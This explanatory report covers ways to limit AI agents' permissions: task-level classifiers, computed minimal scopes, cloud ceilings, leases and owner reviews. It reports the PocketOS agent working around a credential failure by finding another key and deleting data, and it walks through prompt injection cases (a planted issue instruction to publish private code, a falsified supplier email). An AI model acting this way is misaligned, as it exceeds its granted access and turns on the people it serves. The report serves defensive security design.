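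Before the experiments, Noyan decided that the system would be fit for real deployment only if it denied a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and had a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of a permission's grants that were needed, averaged over the permissions.

| Classifier and thresholds | Tasks denied a needed permission | Precision | Average weight granted unnecessarily |
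|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, main setting | 21% | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa-large, 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large, 0.8 for every tier | 27% | 0.941 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, main setting | 11% | 0.842 | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 10% | 0.697 | 2.88 |
| **Noyan's standard** | **under 10%** | **at least 0.90** | none set |

No setting met both conditions. At the main setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 denied a needed permission about half as often as RoBERTa-large, but granted an unnecessary one in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large. The 84.4% result comes from the 0.8/0.6/0.4 setting, where the classifier and role limits together denied a needed permission in 23% of tasks.

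With only 100 test tasks, these rates are rough. Haiku's true denial rate at the main setting could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%. Real tasks may also be harder, because the training and test tasks came from the same invented company and followed the same written policy.

Noyan blames many of the remaining errors on permissions that are too coarse. The permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, and it doesn't distinguish harmless data from sensitive data or one project from another. The experiment therefore shows that a program can narrow the kinds of operation an agent may perform, but not whether it could also pick the right projects.

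As Noyan argues, an attacker can't use a permission that was denied, but the agent may react badly to the refusal. When the PocketOS agent hit a credential problem, it searched for another key and found one. A company introducing task-level scoping should therefore first remove old keys that its agents can read. It should also test how its own agent handles refusals. *Permission Denied* (2026), which ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies, found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

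### Whether agents can predict their own needs

A company could skip the separate classifier and ask the agent's own model which permissions it needs. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. Before each task, a model saw the instruction and the environment and wrote a policy stating which files the agent could read, write or execute. The researchers then checked whether an agent could finish the task under that policy and whether an attack could succeed.

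Frontier models often left out permissions the task required and, in the same policy, granted ones that were unnecessary or sensitive. Making a model more cautious or more generous would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. Longer reasoning didn't help, because it made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Some policies exposed too much, while others were so tight that the task failed.

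Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first simulated carrying out the task and listed everything it would access, then reviewed each entry critically. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested. The study dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better without the extra step.

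Written procedures can also help determine which permissions a task needs. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, whose results for file access appeared earlier, a model turned skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for agents, into tasks. For each task, it also wrote a procedure naming the tools and files needed at every step. A second agent followed the procedure and gave subagents permissions accordingly. Another model checked the results, and 2,871 of 4,413 examples passed. The researchers then removed the procedures and trained a smaller model on what remained, so it had to learn to infer the permissions from the task.

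The share of granted tools that subagents used rose from 59.9% to 73.3%. When the researchers created the examples without the procedures, the share of granted files they used rose by only about 3 percentage points, instead of 24. Most of the improvement in file access therefore depended on a person or model first writing down how to do the work. Even after training, subagents did not use about 40% of the files they could open.

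### Computing the smallest set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which permissions an agent needs without using the model. The system looks up which OAuth scopes permit each operation in the agent's plan, and treats a scope that permits more operations as more sensitive. It then uses integer programming, an optimisation method that here decides whether to include each scope, to find the least sensitive set that covers the whole plan. The user approves the set, and MiniScope checks every call against it.

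Suppose an email service has three scopes: one allows reading, one allows reading and labelling, and one allows everything, including deletion. The program chooses the second scope for a plan to read and label messages. But that scope covers the entire mailbox, so MiniScope can't stop the agent from reading messages unrelated to the task.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. MiniScope made requests take 1% to 6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

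MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may be more than the task needs. If the agent plans to delete messages when it only needs to read them, MiniScope will include permission to delete. The user then has to notice the extra permission, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives little reason to rely on that.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, calls one grant smaller than another if it permits only some of the same operations and nothing else. Two grants can each be enough for a task without either being smaller than the other. For example, an agent that has to read a project's details in Google's BigQuery can use either a BigQuery scope, which covers 286 operations in 10 services and can change data, or a read-only scope, which covers 565 operations in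 27 services.

Xu found such ties in 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks generated from Microsoft's published permission tables and in 3.2% of tasks generated from Google's resource groupings. Real agents may meet ties more or less often than these generated tasks did. A program that returns only one "minimal" grant may hide a choice between broad read access and narrow write access, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

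When Xu gave six frontier models a list of grants that would all work, they picked one with no smaller alternative in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. For 22.1% of their choices, however, another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk, which included the number of write operations. Together with the AuthBench results, this suggests that models are much better at choosing from a list of workable grants than at writing a grant themselves.

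### The dispute over feasibility

Kanchi holds that least privilege for each task cannot be achieved at scale. Permissions follow roles and change slowly, while assignments can change every hour, and no organisation issues new access policies for every ticket. Noyan answers with the argument from the background section that agents' tasks arrive as text, which a program can read in a fraction of a second.

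Kanchi asserts the claim without testing it, and the study of the release platform and incident queue explicitly excludes agents that are tightly confined to each task. Kanchi's fixed rule depends on an assignment record, and a company that keeps this record could also use it to issue a narrow credential. Unlike the fixed rule, a narrow credential protects the company even if somebody steals it or the agent gets around the check.

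Noyan's measurements cover only clearly written tasks in one invented company. How far they apply elsewhere depends on the kind of task the agent is given.

### A routine ticket

Suppose a company's agents handle 200 support tickets a day, and an employee needs five minutes to sort out each one blocked by a missing permission. At the error rates in Noyan's test, RoBERTa-large would block 42 tickets, which would take the employee three and a half hours to sort out. Claude Haiku 4.5 would block 22, which would take just under two hours, but it would grant unnecessary permissions on 84 tickets, compared with 46 for RoBERTa-large. Kanchi's doubts about scale are reasonable on these figures.

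If 90% of the tickets fall into 15 familiar kinds, the company can write a template for each kind and use the classifier only for the other 20 tickets. At the same error rate, the classifier would block about four of them, though it could well do worse because these tickets are unusual. An error in a template needs fixing only once. As Silverlock points out, the number of policies then depends on the number of kinds of task, not the number of runs.

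A template can also have a blank for the project. For a ticket about the payments repository, the blank would become "payments", and the system would check that the person who raised the ticket may use that repository. The agent then has access to one project for one task, without an administrator changing anything. Noyan's conclusion looks right for routine work, although templates achieve this more dependably than prediction alone.

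### An open-ended strategic brief

A manager might instead ask a planning agent to "find out what is most likely to delay next quarter's launches and propose changes". The request is as readable as a support ticket, but it doesn't name the relevant projects, and finding them is most of the task.

Suppose eight of the company's 30 projects are relevant, and a classifier has a 90% chance of including each one, independently of the others. It will include all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A missing project is also harder to notice than a missing permission on a ticket, where an agent that can't open a billing record gets an error. An agent that was never told about project 23 can produce a plan that looks complete.

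Very precise authorisation needs a precisely described task, but a strategic brief is underspecified by nature. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose authorising only the specific operations a task implies, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob, instead of transfers in general. To test this, they had to clean up the task descriptions in an existing benchmark. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the test, the system should block calls based on the original, underspecified descriptions.

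The company could split the brief into smaller tasks. A first run would read the 30 schedules and list the documents worth opening, and a second run would get access to those. This works when the schedules point to the right documents, but it fails in the earlier example, where project 23's dependency on project 7 appeared only in a design document that nobody had reason to open.

Kanchi is therefore more nearly right about which projects a strategic agent needs. Task-level scoping can still limit what the agent does in those projects and for how long. For this brief, the company can grant read-only access that ends when the agent delivers the plan. But if the brief is to "keep the launch plan up to date", the task never ends. The company can issue a new credential for each day's run, which makes a stolen one less useful, but the agent will have much the same access every day.

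### A description altered by an attacker

In Noyan's approach, whoever influences the task description also influences the permissions, a weakness described in the background section. Outsiders often write the description, since it may be a support ticket or a supplier's email.

Suppose a supplier emails the finance department about an unpaid invoice and adds that the task includes sending the payment records to an outside auditor. The classifier may then grant permission to read the database and to email people outside the company. The role limit allows both, because finance staff sometimes need them. The third layer in Noyan's system forbids dangerous combinations, including this one, but exempts finance because the department legitimately writes to auditors and vendors. All three layers could therefore let the attack through.

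Noyan tested only honest descriptions. If an attacker could make the classifier predict every permission, only the role limit would remain, and the reduction in exposure would fall from 84.4% to 27.9%. The company would be no worse off than with ordinary roles, but it would lose the benefit of task-level scoping during an attack. The third layer would help only a little. Without the classifier, it reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

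Setting an agent's permissions before it reads anything but the task description prevents some of these attacks. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. An instruction hidden in a file then can't widen the agent's access, but one hidden in the task description still could.

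Templates offer better protection, because an outsider's text can't add a permission that the template lacks. Under Silverlock's model, a task with unclassified inputs must also start with restricted access or not start at all. But an attacker may still influence which template the system picks. If a customer can get a ticket treated as an "account export" by choosing that category on a form, the agent will get the permissions for account exports. The system should therefore use the most powerful templates only when an employee selects them.

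## Limiting authority over time with ceilings, expiry and review

Task-level scoping does little to limit the authority of an agent whose task never ends, such as a planner that keeps a launch schedule up to date all year. A company can still set a ceiling on the access anyone may grant that agent, make any extra access expire automatically, and have someone decide at fixed dates whether the agent should keep the rest.

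### Ceilings on what anyone can grant

A ceiling is a limit on an agent's authority that applies no matter who approves the grant. Without one, an administrator who gives an agent the wrong role immediately gives it every permission in that role.

On Amazon's cloud, AWS, companies set ceilings with service control policies. A company usually has many AWS accounts, which separate its work much as projects do in Google Cloud, and it can attach a policy to one account, a group of accounts or the whole organisation. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these policies never grant anything. They set the most that users and roles in an account can have, and an agent still needs an ordinary grant. If G is what an agent's grants allow and C is what the policies at every level above it allow, then

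effective permissions = G ∩ C

Allow policies in Google Cloud combine as a union, so adding one can only widen access, whereas adding a service control policy in AWS can only narrow it. If a company's service control policy rules out deleting storage buckets, an agent can't delete one even if the account's administrator gives it every permission AWS offers. The account's root user, who normally has full access to the account, can't delete one either.

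A company can also set a ceiling, called a permissions boundary, on a single role. AWS recommends one for every agent role because the limit holds even if a person or the agent itself rewrites the agent's policies.

Service control policies don't apply to the management account, from which the company runs the whole organisation, so an agent there has no ceiling of this kind. They also don't apply to the special roles that AWS's own services use, or to outsiders who get access through a storage bucket's own policy. If an administrator switches the feature off, AWS detaches all the policies and doesn't reattach them when someone switches it back on.

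AWS manages some policies itself for a limited number of customers. Its *Managed policies for your organization* includes one that applies to all users in a project, who cannot change it. The policy stops them from closing the account or leaving the organisation, which would let them easily escape the company's other limits.

Microsoft applies a ceiling specifically to agents. Its Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts in a company's directory, the system that records users and their permissions. Microsoft does not let anyone assign an agent the most powerful directory roles, such as Global Administrator or User Administrator, or any role the company has designed itself. It also withholds certain permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft's cloud services. Its examples are:

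| Withheld permission | What it would let an agent do |
|---|---|
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Manage every application |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All | Control users, groups, roles and directory settings |
| User.ReadWrite.All | Control every user account |
| Directory.AccessAsUser.All | Use the directory with the signed-in user's access |

An administrator can ordinarily consent to the permissions an app asks for, but can't consent to these permissions on an agent's behalf. For example, an agent that draws organisation charts can have User.Read.All, which lets it read every profile in the company, but not the version that lets it edit them.

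This ceiling keeps agents from taking over the directory, but they can still have broad scope. Microsoft describes the remaining roles as lower-privileged, yet its list of about 80 includes SharePoint Administrator and Exchange Administrator, whose holders manage document sites and email for the entire company. A company that doesn't want agents to hold those roles has to set its own limit.

A ceiling has to be fairly crude because it applies to everybody below it. AWS advises companies to try a new policy on a few accounts before attaching it to the whole organisation, since the policy can lock people out of services they need. Ceilings are best suited to blocking actions that no agent in the company should ever take.

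### Ceilings on combinations

Some authority is dangerous only in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

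The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta" described earlier, but its last property covers attacks that damage data as well as those that steal it.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's incoming email, searches the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a stranger's email could make it forward private messages. The developer can remove any one of them by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, running it in a test environment without real data, or having a person check each draft before it goes to an untrusted address. If the work needs all three properties, Meta says the agent shouldn't run unsupervised.

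The rule applies to a session, which ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. What an agent has read stays in its context after its access ends, so counting only the permissions it holds at one moment would not be enough. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent can browse the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

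Like the trifecta, the Rule of Two would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and presents it as an addition to least privilege.

Strategic agents are hard to fit under the rule because a planner that reads every project already has the first two properties. It therefore needs approval before it acts, which is a further reason to have it propose changes and let managers decide.

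### Just-in-time grants and leases

A company can make most extra access below the ceiling temporary. A just-in-time grant gives an agent a permission when its work requires it, and a lease is a grant that expires automatically. In the CreepScope comparison, on-demand grants that never expired left as much stale authority as full access did.

A lease starts with a request that names the operation, the resource and the duration. A rule or a person can approve it. A rule suits requests that the owner has already agreed to in principle, such as reading any of 30 named projects for an hour. AWS recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. For higher permissions, it recommends a separate request process that revokes them when the operation finishes or the session expires. Somebody can also end a lease early, and in some designs the agent can give it back.

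When a lease expires during a long task, the agent must get a renewal or stop. Unlimited automatic renewal would recreate standing authority, like the refresh token in the background section. Silverlock explains that in Cloudflare's model, the system rechecks the task's original limits at each renewal, and a renewal can't restore authority the agent has lost or extend the task beyond its maximum lifetime.

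Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If an agent is moving dates in 30 schedules and loses access after 18, the other 12 teams are working to dates that no longer fit. It is safer for the agent to prepare all the changes before requesting write access, then apply them as one batch. If the work can't fit into one batch, the agent can record its progress and continue under a new lease.

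The best length for a lease depends on who approves renewals. If a thief steals an agent's credential at a random moment during a three-hour job, a single three-hour lease leaves the credential working for another 90 minutes on average. With 20-minute leases, that falls to 10 minutes, but the agent needs eight renewals. If a rule grants them automatically, this adds almost no time. If a person has to approve each one and takes five minutes, the job takes 40 minutes longer.

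### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues combine these limits in a proposal called elastic least privilege, and add a price for holding authority. The idea of pricing access comes from a 2004 report for the US intelligence community, which suggested giving staff tokens to spend on documents according to risk. One worry about later designs for people was that constant spending decisions would burden them. An agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions, can compare prices at every step without tiring.

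The agent always holds a small set of permissions, called its baseline. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it can obtain without a change of policy. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids certain operations and combinations outright. Any permission above the baseline is leased and draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent's authority returns to the baseline automatically when its leases expire, or immediately if the budget runs out. The agent can also release a permission early so that it stops drawing on the budget.

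A permission's price depends on its weight, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can hold a read permission for up to an hour, a write permission for up to 20 minutes and an administrative permission for just under seven minutes.

A multiplier raises the price as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination's properties the session already has, the multiplier is

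1/(1 − φ)

Parkinson and colleagues base φ on how many of the Rule of Two's three properties a session has. With one property, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. A third would raise φ to 1, where the formula has no finite value, and the system refuses the request however much budget is left. A session keeps a property even after the agent loses the permission that introduced it.

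Repeated requests also cost more. If h is a surcharge factor that starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, the agent pays

cost per minute = 1/(1 − φ) × the sum of h × weight over its leased permissions

In the paper's example, a coding assistant works for a user who has one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. Its baseline lets it read issues in the two public repositories. Since anyone can write those issues, every session already has untrusted input and a multiplier of 1.5. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute.

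At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in the user's public repository. The assistant first leases only permission to read the code. It finds the fault, leases write access at minute 46, and releases both permissions at minute 52.

| Minutes | Leased permissions | Multiplier | Cost per minute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read the code | 1.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
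| 46 to 52 | Read and write the code | 3 | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The multiplier doubles because writing to a public repository lets the agent communicate with outsiders. The 1.22 is the surcharge on the second request. The repair costs 93 units. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 12 units a minute, or 240 in total, and kept write access open more than three times as long.

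At minute 90, the assistant starts summarising issues in the other public repository. One issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant obeys and, from minute 92, requests one private repository a minute. It now has untrusted input and private data, so the multiplier is 3, and the surcharge grows with every request. By the eighth repository, it is using 49.3 units a minute.

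The assistant's budget doesn't cover the ninth repository, so the system asks the owner instead. It adds the next 21 requests to the same question, so the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task that should be summarising public issues. At minute 96 the assistant also tries to open a public pull request, which the ceiling blocks. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories.

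The ceiling prevented the disclosure in this example, while the budget limited how much private code the assistant could access. That limit applies however the model behaves. Starting from a full budget, an agent can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour. Each private repository uses at least 3 units a minute in such a session, so the agent can have at most 300 repository-minutes of access to private code. A standing token for all 48 repositories gives it 2,880 in the same hour.

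Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works in practice. The numbers come from a short simulation with settings that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the model, and they do not show whether planners would respond to the prices. An agent might ignore the prices, or save budget by doing its job badly. Parkinson and colleagues suggest an experiment comparing agents given no price information, an instruction to prefer less privilege, visible prices alone, or visible prices with an enforced budget. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an instruction similar to the one to prefer less privilege helped less once tools began to fail, which gives some reason for doubt.

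The guarantees also hold only if every credential the agent can use comes through the system. Using a token like the one the PocketOS agent found in a file would not count against the budget or be limited by the ceiling. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work. Some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, exceeds the ceiling and needs an exception from the owner.

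### Owners, end dates and revocation

Leases leave an agent's baseline authority in place, so somebody still has to notice when the agent's purpose has ended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), like Microsoft, recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose. It also includes pilots in the inventory and lists what each agent can access and do. *Machine Identity Management*, by the consultancy SPR, adds review and expiry dates and any parent or child agents. Recording parent and child agents is useful because a company that retires a planner may otherwise forget the agents that worked for it.

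A grant should expire when the project it serves is due to end. If a project is due to finish on 30 June, the agent's access to it can end that day unless the owner renews it. This removes forgotten grants, which would last for years if the owner had to act to end them. A grant the agent still needs may lapse while its owner is on holiday, but an early reminder and a named deputy make that less likely.

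Some changes should trigger a review before the scheduled date. OpenAI lists new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments as triggers. It also warns that an update can add a write operation to a previously read-only connection, and recommends blocking the operation until the responsible owner has reviewed it.

Revocation is simplest when the agent has its own identity. In Claude Tag, revoking an identity ends Claude's access everywhere it used that identity. Anthropic contrasts this with auditing an agent's actions across dozens of employees' accounts. For systems from different vendors, Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, could be used to revoke agent identities.

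Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps, and a company needs to do both, then try the old credentials to make sure they fail. OpenAI notes that a token already issued to another service may stay valid after the task has ended, and that work already under way can continue after someone revokes a credential. Cline deleted the wrong key and didn't test whether the old one still worked.

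Sources differ on how long an agent's identity should last. Microsoft recommends a lasting identity with a continuous record. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The system checks these facts at each critical operation, so a changed or compromised agent would fail the check. A company can combine the two approaches by keeping one permanent record for each approved agent and giving every run a temporary identity linked to that record.

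### One planner over a year

The company that wants a planning agent for 30 projects, each with a schedule and a folder of documents, could apply these limits as follows.

The ceiling rules out deleting anything, changing who has access, and opening salary files or legal advice. The baseline lets the planner read the 30 schedules. Once a week, a rule gives it a one-hour lease to read all 30 folders, so it can still find a dependency that appears only in a design document. At the end of the session, it submits a list of proposed changes.

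When managers approve a set of changes, a new session gets a 20-minute lease to edit the affected schedules. It receives only project names and dates, not the documents or the planner's reasoning, so there is no text field that could carry an instruction planted in a customer's bug report. The baseline authority is due for renewal every quarter.

| When | What happens | Schedules in the baseline |
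|---|---|---|
| January | The head of operations becomes the planner's owner | 30 |
| End of March | The owner renews all but one grant, for a project that has become confidential | 29 |
| End of June | Five projects close and their grants end with them | 24 |
| August | Teams create four projects, and three ask to be included | 27 |
| End of September | The owner has left and nobody renews the grants | 0 |
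| Two days later | A new owner takes over and renews them | 27 |
| End of December | The planning programme ends, and the company revokes the identity and deletes the planner's notes | 0 |

With an organisation-wide role, the planner would have kept access to the confidential project in March, gained access to all four new projects in August, and carried on without an owner in October. Under the narrower arrangement, the company goes two days without a planner. The gap is annoying but visible, so it is likely to prompt somebody to appoint an owner.

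The leases reduce exposure far more than the renewals do. If managers approve 40 sets of changes in the year and each affects three schedules, the planner has write access for 40 × 3 × 20 minutes, or 40 schedule-hours, compared with 262,800 for standing write access to 30 schedules. Read access to the folders for an hour a week comes to at most 1,560 folder-hours, compared with 262,800 for standing read access. Like any short grant, the leases mainly help against stolen credentials. The managers who review the proposals have to catch the effects of planted text.

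### The main objections

Temporary access interrupts people because someone has to approve it, not because it expires. Many people who work with agents object that these interruptions drive them back to permanent grants, and the danger is real. If somebody had to approve each folder separately, the planner in the example would generate 52 × 30 = 1,560 requests a year, and its owner would soon ask for a role that ended the requests. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools. In the example, a rule grants the weekly lease, and people make about 40 decisions on plans and a handful on renewals.

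Clear refusals also help, because an engineer who sees only "access denied" is more likely to paste in a key with broad access. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

Approvals can also become routine, as the 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts suggests. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, compares this to attacks in which criminals send an employee login prompts until the employee accepts one. Silverlock would require approval only for changes to a task's template and for high-risk actions that policy already allows in principle. Parkinson and colleagues would use the system's own records to explain access requests to the owner, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls the reasons the agent gives for needing access.

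Blind approval is a serious weakness for the Rule of Two, which relies on human approval in sessions that have all three dangerous properties. Meta accepts that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Renewals can become just as automatic, since an owner with 200 grants to renew every quarter will probably renew them all. It helps to list the doubtful grants first, such as those the agent hasn't used or those whose project has closed.

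The hardest objection to answer is that revoking access doesn't erase what an agent has already read. When the planner's identity ends in December, a year of confidential plans may remain in its saved notes, in reports it wrote, and in other systems that received them. The company can delete the notes if it knows where they are, but it can't undo a disclosure. OpenAI similarly notes that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't address the agent's earlier access to the sensitive records it used to write the message.

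Expiry protects documents the agent hasn't opened yet. For material whose disclosure would do lasting harm, even a short lease may be too long, and it is better to set the limit in the ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues would similarly use the ceiling to limit authority whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use.

### What official guidance recommends

In an August post, NIST warns companies against sharing people's credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under employees' local accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. It says existing standards support short-lived, tightly scoped credentials that work only with a named service. It concedes that just-in-time access is not yet common, even for people and ordinary software.

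Vendors describe time-limited access as the next step. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) summarises coverage of an event held by SailPoint, an identity security vendor. The event's themes included replacing standing privileges with just-in-time access and giving every agent a human owner. This is evidence of what the industry wants to do, but it doesn't show that most companies already do it.

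In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's series on agents, followed in October. The practice guide that Booth and colleagues planned in February would help an administrator more directly, because it would document example systems built in NIST's laboratories from commercial products. The project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

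OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks in applications built on language models. It attributes the problem to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, so narrowing an agent's scope addresses only part of it. OpenAI cites this list and OWASP's separate top-ten list for agents, and recommends testing whether chains of tool calls stay within the task and whether revocation works as intended.

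Neither NIST's August post nor OpenAI's guide specifies how long a lease should last or how often an owner should renew a grant. AWS specifies sessions of 15 to 60 minutes and quarterly reviews, but it doesn't explain how it chose those numbers.
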